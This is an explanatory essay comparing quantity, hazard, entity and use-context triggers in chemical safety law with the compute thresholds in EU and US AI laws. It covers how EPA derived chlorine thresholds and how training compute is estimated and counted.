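# Capability thresholds and use-context triggers in AI regulation, compared with chemical safety law

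## What brings a regulatory duty into force

A regulatory trigger is whatever fact brings a legal duty into force. Laws on dangerous technologies need triggers because many of their duties, such as working out the worst possible accident or paying for an outside audit, cost too much to impose on everyone who handles the technology.

Laws on chemicals and AI have to specify which fact brings a duty into force, because few people would want the same rules for a laboratory's small gas cylinder as for a chemical works, or for a student's homework model as for the product of a company with tens of thousands of chips. Chlorine disinfects drinking water and is used to make plastics, but the gas destroys lung tissue, and a ruptured tank can kill people well beyond a plant's fence. For a plant that stores it, the deciding fact could be the tonnes of chlorine in the tank, the proven toxicity of the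 gas, the size of the firm or the presence of a school across the road. Large AI models write code and answer questions, but legislators in several places fear that the most capable ones could also help somebody build a weapon or break into computer systems. For a company that trains one, the deciding fact could be the amount of computation used in training, the model's performance in a test, the company's revenue or a customer's decision to screen job applicants with the model.

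### Four kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is an amount. In chemical safety law, a quantity threshold is the amount of a substance, held or produced, at which duties begin. Its counterpart in AI law is a compute threshold, an amount of computation used in training. An AI model of this sort consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts these weights repeatedly as the model processes text or other data. Each multiplication or addition this requires is a floating-point operation, or FLOP, and training compute is the total number of these operations. FLOP here measures an amount, as tonnes do, although engineers use a similar abbreviation for a chip's speed in operations per second. The US laws on the most capable models set the threshold at 10^26 operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would need about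 3,200 years to perform that many, and 25,000 such chips at full speed would need about 46 days.

A capability threshold is a level of tested ability at which duties begin, such as the point at which an AI model can give real help with a cyberattack. Hazard classification plays a similar role in chemical law. Laboratories test a substance for toxicity, flammability and other dangerous properties, and regulators classify it by the results. The classification helps determine whether a rule applies and at what amount of the substance.

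An entity trigger is a fact about the company, such as its revenue or spending. AI legislators often use entity triggers, but chemical accident law rarely uses them because a tank of chlorine is as dangerous at a small firm as at a large one.

Finally, a use-context trigger starts a duty when somebody uses a system or substance for a certain purpose or in a certain setting. For example, the Chemical Weapons Convention does not list chlorine as a controlled chemical, and a waterworks may buy as much as it needs, but the treaty bans any amount of chlorine in an artillery shell.

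These facts become knowable at different times, which affects how a law can use them. A plant manager knows how much a tank will hold before ordering it, and an AI company can estimate its compute before a training run starts. The company can find out what the model can do only once there is a model to test. Uses become known later still, and are often controlled by a downstream user or deployer, a firm that works with a substance or model supplied by another.

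### Hazard, exposure and risk

Safety regulators distinguish between hazard, exposure and risk. Hazard is the harm something could do, and exposure is whom or what it can reach. Risk combines the two to describe how likely harm is and how bad it would be.

Chlorine is equally poisonous in a flask and in a rail tanker, but the amount affects how far a cloud can travel, and the location determines who breathes it. A quantity threshold for chlorine is therefore a measure of how far a substance whose hazard chemists have already established could spread.

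A compute threshold looks similar and works differently. The operations hurt nobody, and they are over by the time the model exists. Legislators count them because models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, so the number stands in for hazard. It carries no information about exposure. Suppose two companies train identical models, and one publishes the weights for anybody to download while the other keeps its model on its own servers for its own staff. Their compute is equal and their exposure is not. (The second company still has some: its staff can misuse the model, and the model may have access to the company's own systems.)

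### The chemical regimes

Seven regimes supply the chemical side of the comparison.

| Regime | What it does | What starts its main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Seveso III Directive (EU, 2012) | Aims to prevent major accidents at sites with dangerous substances and to limit the damage. The name recalls a 1976 dioxin release near the Italian town of Seveso. | Quantity on site, in two tiers |
| REACH (EU, 2006) | Obliges manufacturers and importers to register substances and supply safety data. Also restricts some substances and requires permission for uses of others. | Tonnes a year for registration; hazard and use for the rest |
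| Risk Management Program, or RMP (US Environmental Protection Agency, 1996) | Obliges facilities to prepare for accidental releases that could reach the surrounding public. | Quantity in a process |
| Process Safety Management (US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, OSHA, 1992) | Protects workers inside the plant from fires, explosions and toxic releases. | Quantity in a process |
| Toxic Substances Control Act, or TSCA (US, 1976) | Gives the Environmental Protection Agency power over chemicals in commerce, including review of new ones before manufacture. | A new substance, or a significant new use of an old one |
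| Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, or CFATS (US, 2007) | Obliged high-risk sites to guard chemicals against theft and attack. Congress let the programme's authority lapse in July 2023. | Quantity, then an official judgement of the site's risk |
| Chemical Weapons Convention (in force 1997) | Bans chemical weapons, and obliges member states to declare certain chemical activities and admit inspectors. | Purpose for the ban; mostly quantity for declarations |

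Until CFATS lapsed, one American chlorine tank could fall under three of these programmes at once. OSHA's rule protects workers near the tank, the RMP protects nearby residents, and CFATS addressed the risk of theft. The hazard was the same in each case, but the exposure differed, so each programme set its own amounts for chlorine.

### The AI laws

The EU AI Act is the broadest of the AI laws. It bans some practices outright, attaches duties to high-risk uses such as recruitment, and has a separate chapter for general-purpose models. It uses the term "systemic risk" for large-scale risk from the most capable of these models. Maldonado explains in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that the Act presumes systemic risk above a compute threshold, but a developer may rebut the presumption by showing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones.

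American legislators use the term "frontier models" for the most capable general-purpose models. California legislated first, with its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). The act took effect on 1 January 2026, three months after the governor signed it, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Any developer above the compute threshold must publish a report with each new frontier model and notify the state of critical safety incidents. Developers that also exceed a revenue threshold must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

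New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act now follows California closely. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amendment in March 2026, and the act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, New York State Senate bill *S. 8828*, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California allows 15 days. It also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they file a disclosure statement and pay a share of the regulator's costs.

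Illinois joined them on 6 July 2026. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same compute and revenue triggers, and also requires large developers to have a yearly independent audit. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes the audit requirement as a first for a US state AI law. Most of the Act applies from January 2027, and the framework and audit duties apply a year later.

The only federal measure so far is a proposal, the FRONTIER Act, which was introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 and sent to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes a compute threshold and, above it, two tiers of added duties, each defined by revenue and by spending on AI development. Developers in the top tier would have to retain a licensed outside body to assess their safety measures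 continuously. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin defended the spending test as a way to reach a handful of companies and spare startups. The bill would stop states from imposing their own duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but would leave them free to regulate how people deploy and use AI.

None of the four American texts sets a capability threshold. They require developers to define in their frameworks the thresholds they use to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Under New York State Senate bill S. 8828, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation, and up to $3 million for each later one, from a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework. A capability threshold that a company chose itself can therefore become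 legally enforceable, but only if the company's compute and revenue already bring it under the law.

Incident reporting has the same limit. An incident triggers a duty to report, but only for developers above the compute threshold. California encourages these developers to report incidents with their models below the threshold but does not require it.

### A proxy and its two errors

Legislators in all three states worry about catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from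 control. Nobody can measure that risk in a model that does not exist yet, and experts may well disagree about one that does. So the laws start from a proxy that is easy to measure. The main exception is in the FRONTIER Act, which lets the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model on a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk, but only if the model has already crossed the compute threshold.

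From 2027, a California state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions in SB 53. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires the department to consider whether developers can tell before training or deployment that the law will cover them, how simple the determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well as a proxy by these standards. Helen Toner and Timothy Fist made much the same case for it in their summary of a series of expert workshops from the summer of 2023. They called compute relatively straightforward to define, measure and verify, and added that a high threshold automatically exempts small developers because the largest training runs already cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. They also thought that compute alone was unlikely to suffice for long.

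A proxy can cover harmless cases, such as a well-built chlorine store that is just above the threshold but miles from anyone, or a model that took an enormous training run and turned out mediocre. It can also miss dangerous ones, such as a chlorine store just below the threshold beside a school, or a small model derived with little compute from a much more capable one. Maldonado calls over-inclusion a compliance tax on developers whose models pose nothing like a catastrophic risk, and adds that it blurs the line between frontier models and the many merely capable ones. Under-inclusion defeats the law's purpose. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would guard against both errors by requiring the official in charge to set thresholds that include the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and exclude the rest.

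California's legislators knowingly left some potentially dangerous models outside SB 53. According to one finding in AGORA's copy of the law, models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may then need further legislation. All the American texts already exclude specialised biology models, whatever their compute, because they cover only models with broad training data and general abilities. US chemical law partly closes such gaps through the Clean Air Act, which puts a general duty of care on anyone who handles extremely hazardous substances, in any quantity. The American frontier laws contain no equivalent duty for models below their thresholds.

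Whether a case counts as an error also depends on what the proxy is meant to measure. Toner and Fist distinguished two meanings of "frontier AI": models at the moving edge of what AI can do, and models above a fixed level of riskiness. They preferred the moving edge, where uncertainty is greatest and governments most need information. If a model led the field at release but is ordinary three years later, a law aimed at the moving edge should stop covering it. A law aimed at danger should cover it for as long as the danger lasts, since its ability to help with a weapon does not fade when better models appear. California's law and the FRONTIER Act use the same number of operations but have different aims. California's yearly review is meant to keep the definition on models at the frontier of development, while the federal official under the FRONTIER Act would have to follow catastrophic risk.

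### Earlier comparisons

Very little published work compares chemical law with AI law directly. One explicit attempt is a February 2020 blog post by ldodds, *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation*, presented as a thought experiment and not as a detailed or well-researched proposal. ldodds took up the REACH principle of "no data, no market", under which companies bear the burden of showing that their substances are safe, and suggested that AI developers might likewise register their systems, test them by agreed protocols, and share data and costs. The post contains little about triggers. Registration under REACH is triggered by the amount of a substance, whereas the duties ldodds imagined would be triggered by uses such as facial recognition and self-driving cars, and ldodds does not discuss this difference. Most of the comparison below is therefore inference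 from the legal texts and has not been tested in an established literature.

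## How chemical law sets quantity thresholds

To set quantity thresholds, a chemical regulator needs a list of dangerous substances and an amount for each. Toxicology largely determines the list. The amounts also depend on factors such as the size of a drum, the number of sites an agency can supervise and the weather assumed for an accident.

### From a toxicity test to a number of pounds

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) left an unusually full record of how it set the RMP thresholds, because Congress had ordered it to explain them. The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 required the agency to list at least 100 substances that could cause death, injury or serious environmental harm in an accidental release, and to set a threshold for each. Congress named 16 of the substances, including chlorine. EPA's *List of Regulated Substances and Thresholds for Accidental Release Prevention*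 (1994) explains how the agency chose the others and set the thresholds.

EPA started from an older list of 360 extremely hazardous substances, all highly toxic to laboratory animals. It kept those that companies produced and that evaporated easily enough to drift off the site. It used vapour pressure to measure evaporation and first proposed a cut-off of 0.5 millimetres of mercury, based on toluene diisocyanate, one of the 16 substances Congress had named. Commenters objected that Congress had named that chemical for its accident record, not its volatility. EPA then raised the cut-off to 10 millimetres, reasoning that a plant's staff could usually deal with a spill of anything less volatile before much of it evaporated. This change removed 18 chemicals from the proposed list.

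EPA also considered accident history, though the records were not always reliable. It had proposed to list sulphuric acid because several accident reports described clouds of it leaving the site. Commenters replied that some of these clouds came from oleum, a fuming mixture of the acid with sulphur trioxide. EPA then listed oleum instead. The final list had 77 toxic substances and 63 flammable ones.

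For the toxic substances, EPA took the amounts from a ranking method that first appeared in an emergency planning notice by EPA (1986). Environment Canada's *Rationale for the Development of a List of Regulated Substances* (2002), a consultant's report that drew on EPA's documents, gives the formula:

ranking factor = level of concern / V

The level of concern is a concentration in air, measured in grams per cubic metre. EPA mostly used the "immediately dangerous to life or health" value (IDLH) from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. The IDLH is the highest concentration from which a person could escape within 30 minutes without irreversible harm or symptoms that would hinder the escape. If a substance had no IDLH, EPA estimated one from animal tests, for example by taking a tenth of the concentration that killed half the animals.

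V is an index of how readily the substance becomes airborne. For a gas it is 1, on the assumption that everything escapes. For a liquid it is

V = 1.6 × M^0.67 / (T + 273)

where M is the molecular weight and T the boiling point in degrees Celsius. The formula assumes that the liquid has the density of water, lies in a pool one centimetre deep on flat ground and is already at its boiling point.

A lower ranking factor means a more dangerous substance. Chlorine is a gas with an IDLH of 0.087, so its factor is 0.087. Bromine has a slightly lower IDLH, 0.065, but it is a liquid that boils at 60°C, so its V is about 0.14 and its factor is 0.454. EPA sorted the factors into seven bands. The Government of Canada's *Rationale for list of regulated substances under Canadian Environmental Protection Act*, a web edition of the consultant's report, reproduces the bands. The chlorine and bromine examples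 come from the report's appendix.

| Ranking factor | Threshold (pounds) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.01 | 500 | Phosgene (0.008) |
| 0.01 to 0.05 | 1,000 | Fluorine (0.039) |
| 0.05 to 0.1 | 2,500 | Chlorine (0.087) |
| 0.1 to 0.3 | 5,000 | Sulphur dioxide (0.262) |
| 0.3 to 1 | 10,000 | Bromine (0.454) |
| 1 to 10 | 15,000 | Hydrazine (2.485) |
| 10 and above | 20,000 | Chloroform (42.126) |

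Toxicology and physical chemistry determine a substance's place in this table, but not the thresholds in the middle column. EPA set the lowest threshold at 500 pounds because a drum holds roughly that much, and the highest at 20,000 pounds because that was a typical amount for a plant to handle. The highest threshold in the proposed rule was 10,000 pounds. When EPA widened the range, it kept the same ranking method, and the thresholds for 71 of the 77 toxic substances went up.

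The Canadian report calls the principle behind the method "equivalence of harm," meaning that threshold amounts of different toxic substances should do about the same damage. The table does not achieve this. Chloroform's ranking factor is more than 5,000 times phosgene's, yet its threshold is only 40 times as high. If thresholds were strictly proportional to the ranking factors, a site could hold about 2.6 million pounds of chloroform before the law applied. EPA makes a weaker claim on its website, where it describes the method as a relative measure of concern, not a measure of absolute risk.

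EPA considered using a gas dispersion model to calculate, for each chemical, the release that would produce the IDLH 100 metres away. According to the Government of Canada report, switching from moderate to extreme weather conditions changed the result about a hundredfold, and the actual weather during a release could differ from both. EPA therefore did not base the toxic thresholds on dispersion modelling.

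The toxicity data have changed since then. In 1994 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health cut its IDLH for chlorine from 30 parts per million to 10, which is about 0.029 grams per cubic metre. Under the same table, the new value would give a threshold of 1,000 pounds, but the legal threshold is still 2,500 pounds.

Some thresholds rest on mistakes. Environment Canada's consultant recalculated the ranking factors and found that EPA had got the factors for cyclohexylamine and trimethylchlorosilane wrong. The correct factors would have put each substance one band higher. Both errors make the law stricter than EPA's method would, so they have probably cost some companies money without endangering anyone. More than thirty years later, the threshold for trimethylchlorosilane is still 10,000 pounds in PocketLaw's *List of substances*, a copy of the current regulation.

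EPA gave all flammable substances the same threshold, 10,000 pounds, instead of ranking them. Past accidents suggested that a smaller vapour cloud was unlikely to explode. A single number was also simpler, and it matched the one OSHA already used. EPA derived the threshold for explosives most directly from physical effects, setting it at 5,000 pounds because detonating that much produces a potentially lethal blast 100 metres away. It later removed explosives from the list in its *List of Regulated Substances and Thresholds for Accidental Release Prevention; Amendments* (1998).

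Several commenters wanted thresholds that varied by site, with lower limits in crowded districts than in deserts. EPA agreed that such factors affect the risk but saw no workable way to include them in a national threshold. It expected the rule to cover about 118,000 facilities, including refineries, cold stores and water treatment plants, and chlorine alone had a great many uses. Instead, each site covered by the rule would consider population and safety equipment in its hazard assessment. EPA also warned that an amount below the threshold may still be dangerous, which is why the general duty of care applies at any quantity.

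### Named substances and hazard categories under Seveso III

The EU's Seveso III Directive, *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), has two lists in its Annex I. Part 1 lists hazard categories from the EU's general rules on classifying chemicals and gives each a lower-tier and an upper-tier threshold. These are 5 and 20 tonnes for the most acutely toxic category, and 50 and 200 tonnes for the next category down. A new toxic substance therefore has a threshold as soon as its maker classifies it in one of these categories, whereas under the RMP it has none until EPA adds it to the list.

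Part 2 lists nearly fifty substances and gives each its own thresholds, which override those in Part 1. Chlorine's classification would give it thresholds of 50 and 200 tonnes, but its named entry lowers these to 10 and 25. Ammonium nitrate has four entries because its behaviour depends on its grade. The lower-tier threshold is 5,000 tonnes for certain fertilisers that can decompose but are hard to detonate, and 10 tonnes for material rejected for failing the specification.

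A site that reaches the lower tier must notify the authorities of what it holds, and write and carry out a policy for preventing major accidents. An upper-tier site must also produce a safety report showing that the operator has identified possible major accidents and taken the necessary measures against them. It must have an internal emergency plan and give local authorities the information they need for an external one. People who could be affected must receive safety instructions without having to ask. Inspectors normally visit upper-tier sites every year and lower-tier sites every three years. A separate summation rule covers sites that hold several dangerous substances, each below its own threshold.

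The directive contains no formula for its threshold quantities, so nobody can reconstruct them from the text as the Canadian consultant reconstructed EPA's. The upper threshold is 2.5 times the lower one for chlorine, five times for bromine and about seven times for one grade of ammonium nitrate. This variation suggests that experts judged substances case by case.

Expert judgement can still do better than a formula. Methyl isocyanate killed more than 2,000 people in Bhopal, India, in 1984. Seveso III lists it by name with a threshold of 0.15 tonnes, and OSHA, which used no formula, set its threshold at 250 pounds. EPA's method gives it a ranking factor of 0.618 and therefore a threshold of 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes), which is 30 times the Seveso threshold and four times EPA's threshold for chlorine. The formula treats the substance as a liquid evaporating from a shallow pool. At Bhopal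 it reacted with water and generated heat, which can drive far more of a liquid into the air than evaporation from a pool would. EPA could adjust its thresholds for chemical reactivity, but it did not adjust this one.

### Annual tonnage under REACH

Some commenters asked EPA to count a site's average use over a year instead of the amount in its tanks. EPA refused because annual use does not determine how much can escape at one time. REACH, the EU's chemical registration law, uses annual tonnage as its main trigger because it mostly addresses harms other than sudden releases.

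A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and supply data on its properties. The data requirements increase across four tonnage bands, and each band includes the requirements of the bands below it.

| Tonnes a year, per company | Main information added |
|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | Physical properties; skin and eye irritation; skin allergy; a mutation test in bacteria; toxicity of a single swallowed dose; short-term effects on water fleas and algae; biodegradability |
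| 10 to 100 | A 28-day toxicity study; a screening test for effects on reproduction; mutation tests in mammalian cells; short-term effects on fish; a chemical safety report by the company |
| 100 to 1,000 | A 90-day toxicity study; a study of effects on unborn young; long-term effects on water fleas and fish; build-up in living things |
| 1,000 and above | Effects on unborn young in a second species; a study of reproduction that follows the offspring; long-term effects on soil and sediment life; a cancer study in some cases |

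Companies can often use existing data, or argue that a test is unnecessary. They must submit a proposal to the agency before starting the long animal studies in the top two bands.

The preamble to REACH justifies the bands on the ground that volume indicates the potential for people and the environment to be exposed. For example, a manufacturer may sell 5,000 tonnes of a solvent a year in small tins of household paint. No single accident could release more than a fraction of that, yet millions of people will breathe a little of it, and most of it ends up in the air after use. The annual total roughly indicates that exposure, unlike the amount in the manufacturer's largest tank. By contrast, a waterworks may keep 60 tonnes of chlorine in reserve and use very little of it each year, but one accident could release the whole stock.

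Annual tonnage is a loose proxy even for exposure. A factory may make thousands of tonnes of a substance in sealed equipment and turn all of it into something else, so hardly anyone comes into contact with it. REACH sets lighter requirements for such intermediates if they are kept under strictly controlled conditions. It also counts each company's tonnage separately instead of adding up the total for the substance. If ten unconnected importers each bring in 900 kilograms a year, nine tonnes reach the market and none of the importers has to register.

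Tonnage also doesn't indicate how hazardous a substance is, even though the law's purpose is to find out about hazards. The legislators partly corrected for this in the timetable for substances already on the market. Companies had until 2010 to register substances they handled at 1,000 tonnes or more, and until 2018 for those at one tonne, but they had to register known carcinogens by 2010 if they handled one tonne or more.

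The bands go up in powers of ten for administrative convenience. When output of a substance passes 100 tonnes, more people are likely to come into contact with it, and its producer can more easily pay for the study of whether it harms unborn children, though the substance itself is no more harmful than before.

### One substance and three security thresholds

CFATS dealt with deliberate harm. The Department of Homeland Security listed more than 300 chemicals and considered three ways an attacker might use them: releasing them on site, stealing them to make a weapon, or tampering with them so that they did damage later. A chemical could have a separate threshold for each.

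Phosphorus trichloride had thresholds for all three risks of release, theft and sabotage. Manufacturers use this liquid to make pesticides and flame retardants, but it can also be used to make nerve agents, and it gives off toxic gas on contact with water. The release threshold was 15,000 pounds, the same as under the RMP. The theft threshold was 45 pounds, over 300 times lower, because a thief needs only enough to make a weapon and can take it anywhere. For sabotage, the rule set no weight of its own and instead covered any shipment that must carry a warning placard under transport law.

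The counting method also differed. For theft, a site counted only what it held in transport containers, because the contents of a fixed tank are hard to steal.

The Department could set such low thresholds because crossing one only required a site to fill in an online questionnaire. Officials then decided whether the site was high-risk and needed a security plan. If a threshold caught a harmless site, the operator had to do some paperwork but did not have to add security measures.

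The programme lapsed in 2023, so the thresholds no longer have legal force, and the Department cannot use CFATS to make a site report its chemicals or carry out a security plan.

### Chlorine under each law

One of the figures for chlorine comes from an EPA emergency planning rule, which is separate from the regimes above. It requires sites to tell state and local planners when they hold more than a set amount of an extremely hazardous substance.

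| Rule | Chlorine threshold | Where the amount is counted | What it starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPA emergency planning | 100 pounds (45 kg) | Whole facility | Notice to state and local planners |
| CFATS, theft (lapsed) | 500 pounds (227 kg) | Transport containers on site | Security questionnaire |
| OSHA Process Safety Management | 1,500 pounds (680 kg) | One process | Hazard analysis and safety management to protect workers |
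| EPA Risk Management Program | 2,500 pounds (1,134 kg) | One process | Hazard assessment, accident prevention and emergency planning to protect the public |
| Seveso III, lower tier | 10 tonnes (about 22,000 pounds) | Whole site | Notification and accident prevention policy |
| Seveso III, upper tier | 25 tonnes (about 55,000 pounds) | Whole site | Safety report and emergency plans |

The highest threshold for chlorine is about 550 times the lowest. Many American plants buy chlorine in steel "ton containers" that hold 2,000 pounds. One container brings a process under OSHA's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals* (2002), which applies at or above the listed amount. Connecting a second container brings the process under the RMP as well. A European site would reach Seveso's lower tier with its twelfth container.

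OSHA's thresholds are lower than EPA's partly because workers are closer to the chemicals than the public is. Commenters made this point when EPA proposed lower thresholds than OSHA's for 15 substances. After EPA widened its range of thresholds, only methyl chloride still had a lower threshold under EPA's rule. EPA declined to simply copy OSHA's figures because the Clean Air Act required it to consider specified factors, and OSHA had no such obligation.

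OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992) explains that the agency consulted other bodies' lists, including those of EPA, two American states, the World Bank and the original Seveso Directive, and then relied on its own expertise. The White House budget office complained that OSHA should have looked more closely at the accident potential of different chemicals. OSHA conceded that the listed chemicals were not equally dangerous, but answered in part that every plant above a threshold must analyse its own hazards, and that the analysis would show which precautions it needed. A rough threshold does less harm when the duties it triggers depend on the hazards at each site.

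EPA sets two thresholds for chlorine, 100 pounds and 2,500 pounds, although both programmes use the same ranking method. The hazard and the people at risk are much the same, and the main difference is what a facility must do at each threshold. Notifying the authorities is a small burden, so that duty can begin at 100 pounds. EPA argued that more onerous requirements should begin at greater and presumably more dangerous amounts.

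Seveso's chlorine thresholds look lax next to the American ones partly because the two systems count differently. Seveso adds up the chlorine across the whole site, whereas OSHA and the RMP count only what a single accident could release from one process. Suppose a company keeps twelve 2,000-pound containers of chlorine in twelve separate buildings, too far apart for one accident to affect two of them. In Europe, the site would hold almost 11 tonnes and fall into the lower tier. In the United States, no process would hold more than 2,000 pounds, so the RMP would not apply to the site.

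## How AI laws count training compute and where they draw the line

AI developers have to estimate their training compute, often before the training run begins, and the laws differ on what to include in the estimate. Chemical regulators also disagree about which containers to add together, but every container of chlorine has a known weight.

### Two ways to estimate training compute

The quickest estimate for a language model needs only two numbers. One is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, nearly all of which are weights. The other is the number of tokens in the training data, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The formula is

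C ≈ 6 × P × D

where C is training compute, P the number of parameters and D the number of tokens.

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter per token. Predicting the next token takes two, because the model multiplies by the parameter once and adds the result to a running total. Training then traces the prediction error back through the model to work out how to change the parameter, which takes about four more. The formula suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these P should include only the parameters used.

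In July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, so

C ≈ 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25

This is nearly four times the EU threshold of 10^25 operations and a little over a third of the American threshold of 10^26.

The other method starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds and H the peak speed of one chip in operations per second. U is utilisation, the share of that peak speed the chips reach in practice. It is always below 100%, partly because chips spend time waiting for data from one another.

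The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain both formulas and use a peak speed of 989 trillion operations a second for the H100, a common training chip. A company running 16,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would perform about 6.3 × 10^18 operations a second. It would cross the EU threshold on the 19th day, match the training compute of Llama 3.1 after 69 days and reach the American threshold after about six months.

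Outsiders rarely know the utilisation. In two of its worked examples, the Commission had the chip-hours and assumed 50% utilisation. If utilisation was actually 35%, the total compute was 30% below the Commission's estimate.

The guidelines let developers estimate compute by any method as long as, in their best judgement, the estimate is within the same 30% margin of error. A developer could therefore honestly report 8 × 10^24 operations, which is under the EU threshold, for a run that took 1.04 × 10^25.

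### What goes into the total

The formulas don't specify which computing to count. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, found no agreed standard. Published estimates usually cover only the final run of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large, varied body of data. They leave out earlier test runs and any later fine-tuning, which is shorter training for particular tasks or behaviour.

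California's definition, in the copy on the legal website Counsel Stack, counts compute from the original training run and from later fine-tuning and other material modifications. The EU threshold of 10^25 applies to cumulative compute, which includes compute used to make synthetic data (training material generated by an AI model). If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100, unless the data are publicly accessible. It can leave out compute used for safety tests and for failed experiments that only taught its staff something.

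The unit also differs slightly, since the EU Act counts floating-point operations and California's law counts integer operations too. Under the Commission's guidelines, a low-precision operation counts as much as a high-precision one, although chips perform low-precision operations faster.

These counting rules rest on limited evidence. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) advised the Commission on how to measure compute. It says that several companies had recently released models specialised in reasoning, but only the Chinese company DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. Much of the guidance therefore drew on limited data and informal discussions with company employees.

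### Where 10^26 and 10^25 came from

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, set the first compute threshold in force. It required companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the federal government about the training, the protection of the weights and the results of safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the order set the threshold a thousand times lower, at 10^23. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025.

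The executive order's 10^26 threshold remained in use after the order ended. In February 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a frontier model bill with a compute threshold. The legislature passed it, but the governor vetoed it. California then adopted SB 53, which uses 10^26, as do the later American texts. None of them includes the order's lower threshold for biology models.

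EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 operations in December 2023, less than six weeks after Biden signed his order. The EU adopted the AI Act in June 2024.

Neither the order nor the Act derives its threshold from a measured danger, so nobody can recalculate it as Environment Canada's consultant recalculated EPA's thresholds. The best clue to why these numbers were chosen is the size of the leading models at the time. The research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. On that estimate, the EU threshold was about half of GPT-4's training compute, and the American threshold was about five times GPT-4's compute. A company that repeated GPT-4's training run would have come under the EU rules but would not have had to report under the American order.

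Legislators had evidence that compute mattered. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes research on scaling laws, which show that a model's loss, the error in its predictions, falls fairly smoothly as training compute rises. Practical abilities are harder to forecast. Early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, and performance then jumped once training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers reply that such jumps come from scoring methods that give no credit for nearly correct answers. Either way, scaling laws could predict the loss of a model trained with 10^26 operations, but not whether it could help somebody make a weapon.

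The article also estimates that training compute for leading models grew by a factor of four to five a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that rate, compute grows tenfold in 17 to 20 months, so the gap between the two thresholds equaled roughly a year and a half of growth.

Erben and colleagues recommended using compute to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, and advised against using it to track a fixed level of capability. Both compute thresholds are easier to defend as ways to identify the most advanced models than as measures of danger. EPA's thresholds were also partly arbitrary, but EPA had an estimate of how much chlorine in the air would injure someone, and no comparable figure exists for training operations.

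### The EU's two tiers

The AI Act has one tier for all general-purpose models and a narrower one for models with systemic risk. It defines a general-purpose model as one that displays "significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. Developers cannot easily check a model against that definition, so the Commission added a compute figure in its guidelines. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or make images or video from text.

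Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) records that the Commission first proposed a threshold of 10^22. The Commission raised the figure because several of the small models used to set it came from universities and research non-profits, and it did not consider those models representative of the ones the law should cover.

The final figure comes from eight unnamed models with roughly a billion parameters each, a size that the Act's preamble associates with general abilities. Their training compute ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. One model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold, while one with 600 million is above it because its developer trained it on far more text.

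The 10^23 figure is only an indication that a model is general-purpose. A model trained with 10^24 operations is not general-purpose if it only transcribes speech, and a model below the figure is general-purpose if it has broad abilities.

Developers in this tier must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. Those that release a model under a free and open-source licence can be exempt from the documentation duty.

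The second threshold is in the Act itself. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the law as of 27 July 2026, still gives the original figure of 10^25. The Act presumes that a model trained with more compute than this has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and so classifies it as a model with systemic risk. Its developer must then evaluate the model, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and tampering. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control among the dangers.

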